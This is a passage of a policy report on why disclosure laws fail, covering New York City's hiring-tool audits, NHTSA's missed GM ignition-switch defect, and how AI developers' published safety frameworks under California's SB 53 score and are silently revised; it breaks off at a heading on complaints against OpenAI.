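The department lacked expertise partly by its own choice. It had arranged for the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help it assess hiring tools, but the Comptroller found that it seldom asked for that help. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes the expertise as "underused". The department had also written a workbook for its own investigations but did not use it for these reviews.

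In reply, the department blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That defence is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence and the law makes it unusually hard for anyone else to collect. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it would consult the technology office, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

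Sources disagree about whether the department had the power to do more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no authority to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that it could but rarely had. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale expects it to look closely at algorithmic decisions. A subpoena could establish why an employer had posted nothing, which the 155 students could not determine.

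### Which failures experts could have fixed

Expertise would have done little about the missing supply-chain statements. A clerk with a list of large companies could have checked which of them had posted one online. The missing bias audits are a harder problem, because someone has to find out how an employer uses its software. A technologist could help decide whether a program counts as an automated tool, but an investigator mainly needs the power to question hiring managers, who can say how much weight the program's score carries.

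Lawmakers could require every large employer in the city to declare whether it uses hiring software and, if it thinks the law doesn't apply, to explain why. An employer that filed nothing would then clearly be in breach, and one that lied could face a penalty. Lawmakers could also broaden the definition of the tools the law covers. From October 2027, Connecticut will cover any tool whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, though it will require only notices, not audits.

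Experts would have been even less useful for the empty statements. When a company states that it has taken no steps against forced labour, a specialist has nothing to assess, and the company has obeyed the law. Only a rule about conduct would change that. Illinois has had such a rule since January 2026, when it became illegal to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

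Expertise could have made the most difference in the bias audits. A statistician might have noticed unsuitable test data or a misleading choice of groups. But some of what the department missed, such as whether an employer had posted its results properly, called for care and a checklist rather than expertise. And no statistician could work out the sex of applicants who had left the question blank. Wright and colleagues add that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the software company's training data and internal systems, so a government expert who saw only the published summary would know even less.

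SB 53 avoids the worst of these problems. A large developer has to carry out the promises in its framework, whereas the supply-chain laws leave companies free to do nothing. The test for which companies it covers is also clearer than New York City's:

| Law | What brings a company under the law | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| California's supply-chain act | Being a retailer or manufacturer in the state with receipts above $100 million | Yes, if it publishes accounts |
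| Section 54 | Turnover above £36 million | Yes, if it publishes accounts |
| Local Law 144 | The weight that it gives to hiring software | Rarely |
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require revenue above $500 million | Revenue often, computing seldom |

Only a few companies can afford to train models on this scale, so a large developer could not easily escape notice. But developers covered by the law still judge for themselves whether a new version of a model is "substantially modified", whether a change to the framework is "material", and whether something that went wrong was a critical safety incident. If Cal OES receives no incident reports from a developer, there may have been no incidents, the developer may have missed one, or its lawyers may have decided that an event did not qualify. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot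 count them company by company, as the Cornell students counted audits. California could require each large developer to state every three months that it had no reportable incidents, and to list the events it considered and ruled out.

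## General Motors' ignition switch and the safety reports regulators misread

An agency can also receive many reports and fail to understand them. For more than a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can require carmakers to recall dangerous vehicles, collected complaints, crash reports and company data about General Motors (GM) cars with a faulty ignition switch. Its staff twice looked at why the airbags in these cars were failing, but did not open an investigation either time. Unlike Cal OES, NHTSA could demand documents and inspect company records, so a lack of legal power does not explain the failure.

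### A key that turned too easily

GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the switch out of the "run" position. The faulty switches needed much less, so a knee against the key ring or a bump in the road could turn the key while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that triggers the airbags shut down.

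GM admitted much of what follows in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York. Tests before production showed that the ignition switch did not meet the specification. The engineer in charge, who wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell", approved it anyway. It went on sale in the Saturn Ion in 2002, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. GM later rejected a change to the key that would have made the problem much rarer and cost less than a dollar a car.

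GM acknowledged 15 deaths to prosecutors, but its victim compensation fund accepted far more claims. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the toll at 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries.

### What carmakers had to report

NHTSA's early-warning system dates from a 2000 law. Every three months, carmakers must send the agency counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealer reports. They must also send documents about individual incidents, including every claim that a fault killed or injured someone, and "field reports" describing problems with particular cars. Staff found the field reports the most useful, because the counts did not identify individual vehicles.

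After the recall, the Transportation Secretary asked for an audit, which the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General published as *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015). The audit found that carmakers had to sort faults into 24 categories, although an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 parts. A company could report a broken airbag component inside a seat under airbags, seats or electrical systems. When companies asked which category to use, NHTSA's analysts left the choice to them. The agency's investigative chiefs considered the resulting counts of little use.

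Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it eventually recalled, and the public sent 9,266 complaints about the same models. These totals cover faults of every kind, but some of the reports described the switch defect exactly. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and explained that a service manager had turned the ignition by hitting her keychain with his knee.

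### The investigation that never opened

NHTSA received the best evidence in 2007, about a Wisconsin crash that had killed two teenagers in a 2005 Cobalt. A state trooper discovered that the ignition switch was in the "accessory" position, and he found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalts switching off while moving. He concluded that the switch's position had prevented the airbags from deploying. GM's internal investigation later found that he had diagnosed the problem better than GM's employees had, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

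GM gave NHTSA the trooper's report that June. Two NHTSA employees read it, and neither noted his explanation. One of them, an airbag investigator, saw from the car's data recorder that the switch had been in the accessory position, but blamed the long delay between the first and final impacts. Researchers at Indiana University, who had studied the same crash for NHTSA, also suggested that the switch was responsible. The defects office told the Inspector General that its staff had not reviewed the researchers' report.

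The Los Angeles Times (2015), citing NHTSA's own review, reported that the agency's investigators wrongly believed newer airbags, like older ones, kept running on reserve power even with the engine off. An investigator who believed this could see that the switch was in the wrong position and still think it irrelevant.

In September 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation into airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and four deaths. The proposal did not mention the ignition switch as a cause. A panel rejected it in November without recording why. Staff later said the panel had thought the airbags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seatbelts and the cars had left the road. The airbag investigator also argued that complaints were no more frequent than for similar cars. NHTSA's head of enforcement, who was not at the meeting, wanted to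 learn more quickly because people had died. The agency assigned the employee who had proposed the investigation to monitor the problem, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over.

NHTSA had several more chances:

| When | What reached the agency | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Findings on another fatal Cobalt crash with the switch in "accessory" | Two employees reviewed them; neither reported the results |
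| 2010 | New complaints about Cobalt airbags | Reconsidered the 2007 proposal, then dropped it because the complaint rate was falling |
| 2011 | A comparison of 22 models, with the Cobalt second for airbag-related injury incidents and fourth for fatal ones | Opened no investigation |
| 2012–13 | 13 field reports on Cobalt airbags that may have involved the switch | Reviewed one; the agency's software could not read GM's new .docx files |
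| 2013 to the recall | 926 complaints about the models later recalled | Sent 27 for closer review; took no action on the 11 that alleged front airbag failures |

Nobody noticed the problem with the .docx files until after the recall.

### Who was reading

The defects office had 51 staff and $10 million a year, according to Autoblog (2015). In 2014 it received nearly 78,000 complaints. The Inspector General found that one employee did all the initial screening, about 330 complaints each working day, while spending half the day on other duties. He decided within seconds whether each complaint needed another look, and set aside about 90%. Eight colleagues examined the rest.

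Three of those eight dealt with airbags, and none of the three had training in them. NHTSA hired one of the three, who had no background in engineering or cars, to review child seats, then moved that person to airbags in 2008. The staff who interpreted statistical tests of the early-warning data had no training in statistics. One test should have given the same result each time they ran it on the same data, but the results varied, and managers did not consider this a problem. The audit mainly describes the office as it was in 2014 and 2015, so it is imperfect evidence about the decision in 2007.

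Even experts would have struggled with some of the data. Between half and three-quarters of complaints from the public named the wrong part. One complaint described an Ion that stalled when the driver's knee hit the keys, and NHTSA's contractors filed it under "headlights". Some carmakers wrote "strange odor" in their field reports to avoid the word "fire". An AI developer that describes an incident in its own words could do the same.

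NHTSA had the authority to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it for early-warning data. The head of its defects office said the agency relied on the "honor system". One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees asked the company about discrepancies in late 2011 or early 2012, but the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omissions in October 2014.

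The office also made the job harder than the law required. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency could force a recall by showing that a fault was serious and frequent, without finding its cause. But the manager in charge of screening expected staff to find the cause before they proposed an investigation. This was the hardest part of the problem, and the staff had little technical training. They also generally lacked the carmaker's documents, because the office seldom demanded those until it had opened an investigation.

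### The lawyer and the engineer

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse in Georgia, died in March 2010 after her 2005 Cobalt lost power and veered into oncoming traffic. Her parents hired Lance Cooper, a lawyer with a handful of employees, who sued GM in 2011. In a lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Cooper obtained more than 32,000 pages and questioned about a dozen GM engineers, Claims Journal (2014) reported. When GM resisted some of his requests, a judge ordered it to produce more.

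In October 2012 Cooper contacted Mark Hood, a forensic engineer in Florida, about the switch. NSPE's *Florida PE Helps Solve GM Ignition Switch Mystery* (2014) describes his investigation. Hood found that a replacement switch from a dealer was harder to turn than one from a 2005 Cobalt. Slides from his firm, McSwain Engineering (2014), give the torque as 17.57 newton-centimetres for the new switch and 9.24 for the old one, far below GM's minimum. He then collected switches from wrecked Cobalts in salvage yards, X-rayed them and took them apart. A small spring-loaded pin was longer in the newer switches, so somebody at GM must have changed the design.

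In April 2013 Cooper showed the X-rays to the GM engineer who had been in charge of the switch, who denied knowing of any change. The next day the engineer took apart two switches and saw that Hood was right. He had in fact authorised the new pin in April 2006 without giving the switch a new part number, so nobody could tell the good switches from the bad ones by looking at them.

GM settled with the Meltons in September 2013 and announced its first recall in February 2014. Cooper then wrote to NHTSA that other models had the same fault, and six days later GM more than doubled the recall. Sean Kane, a safety analyst who had worked on the lawsuit, said that Cooper "single-handedly set the stage" for the recall.

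Kane's claim is a little overstated. GM engineers had traced the airbag failures to the switch in the spring of 2012, before Hood joined the case, and the Meltons' lawsuit was about losing control of the car, not about airbags. But GM's staff had been putting off a recall partly because they could not explain why only the older cars were affected, which Hood's discovery explained.

Cooper still needed expertise, but the lawsuit gave him a reason to pay for it and a single crash to focus it on. NHTSA's screeners had thousands of complaints and little to gain by pursuing any one of them. Several told the Inspector General that they hesitated to propose investigations like ones their managers had already rejected.

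Discovery is a poor substitute for a regulator in other ways. It began only after someone died and her family found a determined lawyer, and GM did not recall the cars until almost four years after the crash. A court order barred Cooper from sharing material that GM had marked confidential, and the settlement was confidential too. In June 2013, two months after the engineer saw the X-rays, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a 2007 Cobalt whose airbag did not deploy. Discovery also did not uncover everything. The Meltons later tried to reopen their case, alleging that GM had fraudulently withheld information before they settled, according to Claims Journal's *Lawyer Wants to Revive GM Ignition Switch Death Lawsuit* (2014).

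### Whether a better reader would have found it

NHTSA defended itself by saying that GM had not told it in time about the connection between the switch and the airbags. GM did make the connection hard to find. A manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, and GM filed a later version of the bulletin under "steering". GM also reported the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed parts, although the trooper, whose report was in the same file, had blamed the switch for the airbag failure.

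GM staff then kept the defect from NHTSA for about 20 months after identifying it, although the law gave the company five working days to report a safety defect. During that time they assured the agency that GM handled such problems promptly. NHTSA (2014) fined GM $35 million, the maximum, for the late report. Failing to report a defect was not itself a crime, so prosecutors charged GM with concealing facts from its regulator and with wire fraud. GM forfeited $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement.

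GM's own engineers, who could examine any document or part, also took years to solve the problem. The breakthrough came at a salvage yard, when one of them noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned. The group sent someone to a bait and tackle shop for scales used for weighing fish, so they could measure the force. Since the engineers needed until 2012, a well-trained regulator might have needed as long.

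But the 20 months of concealment cannot explain NHTSA's 2007 decision. *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) summarises a report by the Republican majority on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which concluded that the agency had ample information by then. The best evidence for this comes from another lawsuit, over a crash in Virginia. In June 2012 an expert for the plaintiffs blamed the switch for the airbag failure, citing GM's bulletin and the Indiana University study. NHTSA had received the study and a version of the bulletin in 2007.

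The expert had only one crash to explain, while NHTSA's staff would have had to pick those two documents out of thousands. Still, someone who knew how the airbags got their power would have had good reason to ask GM about the switch as soon as the trooper's report arrived. Better training would probably have led to an investigation in 2007. It is much less certain that GM would have answered NHTSA's questions honestly. The Inspector General did not examine whether GM had disclosed everything it should have, so we cannot tell from the audit how much of the blame belongs to GM and how much to NHTSA.

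### What changed at the agency

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the Inspector General's recommendations. It said crash investigators would attend the meetings where managers choose what to investigate, and staff would look for ways a fault in one system could disable another. It also brought in three outside experts for advice and, Autoblog reported, sought 380 more workers and another $90 million. Safety Research & Strategies, the firm that Kane runs, complained in its *Response to NHTSA's "Path Forward"* that investigators still routinely rejected findings from outside the agency and the industry.

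The reforms started slowly. A follow-up audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan but had not carried it out.

A fuller audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), found that NHTSA's defect investigation office had grown from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Yet the office opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 from 2015 to 2017. It missed its deadlines in 26 of the 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019, and in seven of the eight sampled from 2021. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open an average of 617 days in the earlier sample and 296 in the later one, though half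 of the later investigations were still unfinished.

The office had also devised a scoring system to put the most urgent problems first, but 41% of the potential defects under review, including some involving fires and fuel leaks, had no score. In another case, staff decided not to investigate because they understood from discussions with the manufacturer that it would soon act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall discussing the problem.

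The number of investigations is an incomplete measure of the office's work, because carmakers often recall vehicles after informal discussions with its staff. In 2019 the office oversaw 966 recalls and opened 88 investigations of all kinds. The auditors checked deadlines, records and procedures, but did not test whether the larger staff would now recognise a defect like GM's.

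## The safety frameworks AI developers publish

NHTSA's screeners had more reports than they could read. Only twelve companies had published AI safety frameworks by late 2025, few enough that several researchers have read them all. This makes it possible to test the charge that the frameworks are boilerplate. Much of the text is more specific than boilerplate, but it tends to turn vague where a firm promise might force a company to delay a model.

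### What a framework promises

In a typical framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, commits to testing its models for it, and describes what it will do if a model has that ability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, other companies promised to write their own.

Some of the promises are fairly precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out OpenAI's threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model crosses it if OpenAI can make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. People could disagree about what counts as a generation, but the threshold is specific enough that the point of disagreement would be clear.

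The framework that xAI (2025) published two days before SB 53 took effect set a numerical limit on dishonesty as a condition for releasing a model. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study of how these documents change, quotes the condition as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of honesty. Anyone with access to the model could run the test and check whether xAI had met the limit. But the limit was very lax, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

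xAI (2026) replaced that framework six months later. The company now undertakes to apply acceptance criteria, "incorporating a margin of security", to decide whether each risk is acceptable. An outsider would struggle to show that xAI had broken this promise, because xAI chooses both the criteria and the margin.

### Who has published one

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) quotes a Georgetown University researcher as saying that the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things".

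Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, contains these documents from the largest American developers:

| Developer | Date of latest main framework | Separate compliance or governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Yes, latest version July 2026 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Yes, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | None in the collection |
| Meta | April 2026 | None in the collection |
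| Microsoft | February 2026 | None in the collection |
| xAI | June 2026 | None in the collection |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None in the collection |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | None in the collection |

Anthropic and xAI explicitly presented a framework as meeting SB 53. For the other developers, the table shows only that a document exists. No one seems to have published a check of whether each company's framework covers the ten topics. An old date does not prove a breach, because a developer can review its framework every year and leave it unchanged.

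Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no safety framework by early June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). California's law may not cover them, so they have not necessarily broken it. But Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised a framework at Seoul, though there was no penalty for breaking that promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both among six signatories that had not published one.

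Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety documents, which complicates enforcement. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its new compliance framework because they found the older policy more comprehensive. SB 53's fines apply to the framework a company publishes under the law, so a company may be able to keep its more ambitious promises in a second document that is harder to enforce. The law's ban on misleading statements might still apply to that document.

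### Scores out of 100

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept from each danger, perhaps as a number of deaths. A company scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it made an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

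Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Area | Median | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
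| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The frameworks are weakest in important areas. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for committing to look for kinds of risk they had not already thought of, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

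Other parts of the frameworks are quite specific. Amazon spends nearly three pages on how it protects its models against theft and names the encryption standards it uses, whereas xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Companies have good reason to keep some security details private, but Amazon evidently thought it could reveal this much without helping a thief. Meta describes specific ways a model might cause a catastrophe, and xAI, despite its thin section on security, breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

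Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet. They scored what companies had promised rather than what they did, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly. The ranking is also open to question because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. A firm that does not build the most powerful models may also find strict promises easy to make. The scores are already partly out of date, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all replaced the versions that Stelling and colleagues read.

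The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using more recent evidence. They gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+ and xAI's a D. The experts complained that thresholds were rarely quantitative and that it was often unclear who had authority to stop a release. Their assessment broadly matches the earlier study, but this is weaker corroboration than it seems because the institute assessed frameworks under the same four headings.

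Transparency had also been getting worse more generally. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose latest edition came out in December 2025, scores how much developers disclose about their models across many subjects. According to Zhu, its three editions show an early improvement followed by a decline. All three came out before SB 53 took effect, so they cannot show whether the law has helped, but the decline weakens the argument that companies would have become steadily more open on their own.

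### Changes the changelog leaves out

SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its promises without permission, so a reader needs to know what has changed. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations they had published for their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies.

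A change counted as material if it altered what a promise covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Rewording alone did not count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the company's explanation would know about it.

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that this reader would miss. The strict rate counts a change as silent unless the company made clear what had changed and in which direction. The lenient rate counts a change as silent only if the company did not mention it even in general terms.

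Suppose that an imaginary developer makes ten material changes and publishes a short changelog:

| What changed | Direction | What the changelog says | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 12 months, not every six | Weaker | "Testing is now yearly instead of half-yearly" | Announced |
| Tests for manipulation | New | "Added tests for manipulation" | Announced |
| Safety chief approves all releases, not only major ones | Stronger | "Safety chief now approves every release" | Announced |
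| Results due in 30 days, not 60 | Stronger | "Results now due in 30 days, not 60" | Announced |
| Security audit every two years, not every year | Weaker | "Updated the audit schedule" | Partly announced |
| Board receives summaries, not full reports | Weaker | "Revised reporting to the board" | Partly announced |
| Outsiders test safeguards "where appropriate", not always | Weaker | "Refined safeguard testing" | Partly announced |
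| No promise to pause training | Removed | Nothing | Silent |
| No numerical danger threshold | Weaker | Nothing | Silent |
| Anonymous reporting for contractors as well as staff | Stronger | Nothing | Silent |

The strict rate counts the three partly announced changes and the three silent ones, so it is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes, so it is 30%.

The real figures are close to these. Companies published some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies clearly announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate is 252 ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them.

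The rate depends partly on how finely one divides the text, because changelogs usually describe themes rather than single sentences. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments loosened them, by weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, including 57 that Meta added in 2026. If each of those counts as an improvement, only about 48% of all the material changes loosened a framework. Zhu did not try to measure whether the new commitments mattered more than the loosened ones.

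Companies also described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, though they mentioned both about as often. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%.

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned a model that made AI progress much faster, "e.g. 2x", than it had been from 2020 to 2024. In September 2025 the company replaced the number and the dates with a comparison to "historical rates". In its announcement, it described the thresholds as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. In April 2025 it replaced that promise with a clause that left outside testing to its own discretion, and it did not mention the change in its 12-item changelog.

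A company can be candid about an unwelcome change. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk level. It now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down, and it says so plainly in its changelog.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In 2026 it changed this to every 12 months, saying the new schedule was meant "to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both require a review once a year. The change is one of the few direct signs that disclosure rules have altered a framework, and the rules seem to have given Microsoft a reason to discuss improvements less often.

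Some changes come without a new version number. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same number but no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones. New York employers also made changes hard to trace when they posted each new bias audit over the last. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from its host site, so readers cannot check the published list of changes against the old text.

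### How far to trust the figures

The main weakness of *Silent Revision* is that only one person judged the changes. Zhu wrote the coding rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputed cases. Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks. Zhu has published the coding and the documents, so others can redo the work.

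As a check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material and whether they strengthened or weakened a promise. Agreement was much lower on whether the company had announced a change, and fell below the level researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial.

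The strict rate still seems fairly reliable. An extensive recheck lowered it only from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is therefore much less reliable, and another careful reader might well change it again.

Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The study also does not show that companies meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the main themes of a revision and forget the details. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why companies describe weakenings more vaguely than improvements. Zhu thinks a better explanation is that organisations like to display what they have added, though even this need not be deliberate.

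Outsiders have clearly been willing to read these documents, as supporters of disclosure hoped, but it is less clear that their reading has changed anything. Neither Stelling and colleagues nor Zhu reports a developer restoring a promise because someone noticed it was gone.

### A duty to list every change

SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the European code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either rule with a few honest paragraphs about its general approach and still leave readers unaware of most of the changes.

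Anthropic's explanation of its largest revision, in February 2026, was more than 14,000 words long. In it, Anthropic openly defended dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally. But by the strict measure, the explanation left out 58 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

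Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the revision would meet much of this requirement. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but did not for the largest. Zhu traced one of these marked-up revisions and found five material changes. The marked-up copy showed all five, but by the strict measure, Anthropic's written summaries did not mention two of them.

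An official with no technical training could enforce this duty, because the official would only have to check whether the developer had disclosed a change to a threshold, not judge whether the threshold was sensible. The official would compare the old and new versions with ordinary software, then look for each difference in the developer's list. The eight revisions that companies explained contained an average of 49 material changes each, which would take a few days to check.

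A list of changes would also make false-statement liability more useful. A company that omits a change from a general justification can say it was only summarising. If it had to certify that the list was complete, the same omission might count as a misleading statement.

Companies would argue about which changes were "material", which SB 53 does not define. But this was one of the questions Zhu's coders agreed on most, which suggests that a written definition could work. It would sometimes be harder to classify a change as strengthening or weakening a promise, because 54 of the 306 changes to existing promises did both in different respects. A developer could also hide an important deletion among hundreds of trivial edits, so California would need to require the list as well as the marked-up copy.

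The existing duty has not visibly helped. Among the revisions that companies explained, the strict rate was 60% for the three finished before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five finished afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to prove anything. xAI's June 2026 revision weakened or removed 24 commitments, including the honesty threshold, and Zhu found no explanation for it. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. The company may have published a justification elsewhere, and an official could find out by asking for it.

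Even a perfect list would leave other problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that require developers to describe their training data. Daniel Ho, who rechecked the Los Angeles restaurant grades, is a co-author.

A specification gap arises when a law requires information that does not serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers state whether their training data include copyrighted work, but an author who wants to know whether a company used a particular book would need some way to search the data. An enforcement gap arises when nobody can check a disclosure. A model may have learned from a book without ever reproducing it, so testing the model won't reveal whether the developer's summary was accurate. An impact gap arises when published information changes neither what companies do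 nor what the public understands.

A duty to list changes would narrow the enforcement gap, because both versions of a framework are public. It would not address the specification gap, because describing how a developer approaches catastrophic risk need not reduce that risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* says the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This criticism is a little unfair, since large developers must also carry out what they publish. The impact gap would remain too, because readers cannot tell from a framework's text whether a company follows it or whether its tests support its claims.

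### The case for flexible promises

Developers have a serious argument for vague wording. The science is young, so a company that commits to a particular test or number may be stuck with a bad one. xAI's honesty threshold, for example, was easy to check but would have been a poor guide to whether a model was safe. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law preserves flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

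Stelling and colleagues point out that loose and changing commitments may be reasonable if a framework is meant to help a company learn, but are a problem if it is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account. They think current frameworks are better suited to learning. California's law, however, treats the frameworks as promises that the state can enforce.

Competition gives developers another reason to avoid firm commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One company's restraint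 may achieve little if the others carry on, but if every company can relax its rules when a rival does, all of them may end up following the least careful.

Immature science can excuse only some of the vagueness. It is a good explanation for the low scores on risk analysis, where the best commitments from all twelve companies would together score only 39%. But it doesn't explain the governance scores well, since the best commitments there would together score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Risk officers and internal auditors have long been standard at banks and airlines. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, though appointing one requires no advance in machine learning. Some companies may have such an executive and not mention it, but they could easily disclose this.

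Developers do not need vague wording to stay flexible, because they can replace a threshold whenever the evidence changes. However, they cannot ignore a threshold while it is still in the framework, and the risk of a fine may explain their preference for vague promises better than scientific doubt does.

In Zhu's figures, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing promises before SB 53 took effect in 2026 and 72% afterwards. One might expect that share to have risen if the fear of fines were making frameworks weaker. But the comparison covers only twelve revisions, and companies could see the law coming, so any effect may have begun earlier.

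Legislators could require firm commitments on matters that a company already controls, such as who can stop a release, how often it tests its models and how long outside evaluators get with them. They could let developers keep their danger thresholds provisional, provided that each threshold is specific and the company lists every change to it.

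## The watchdog complaints against OpenAI

A vague promise is especially hard to enforce when the company that made it also decides what it meant. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has run into this problem twice. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards it had promised. In September it accused OpenAI of leaving out promised risk ratings for GPT-6 Astra and two earlier releases. Both times it compared a safety framework with OpenAI's system cards, as supporters of disclosure hope outsiders will do. OpenAI denies both accusations, and no court has ruled on either.

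### A safeguard missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

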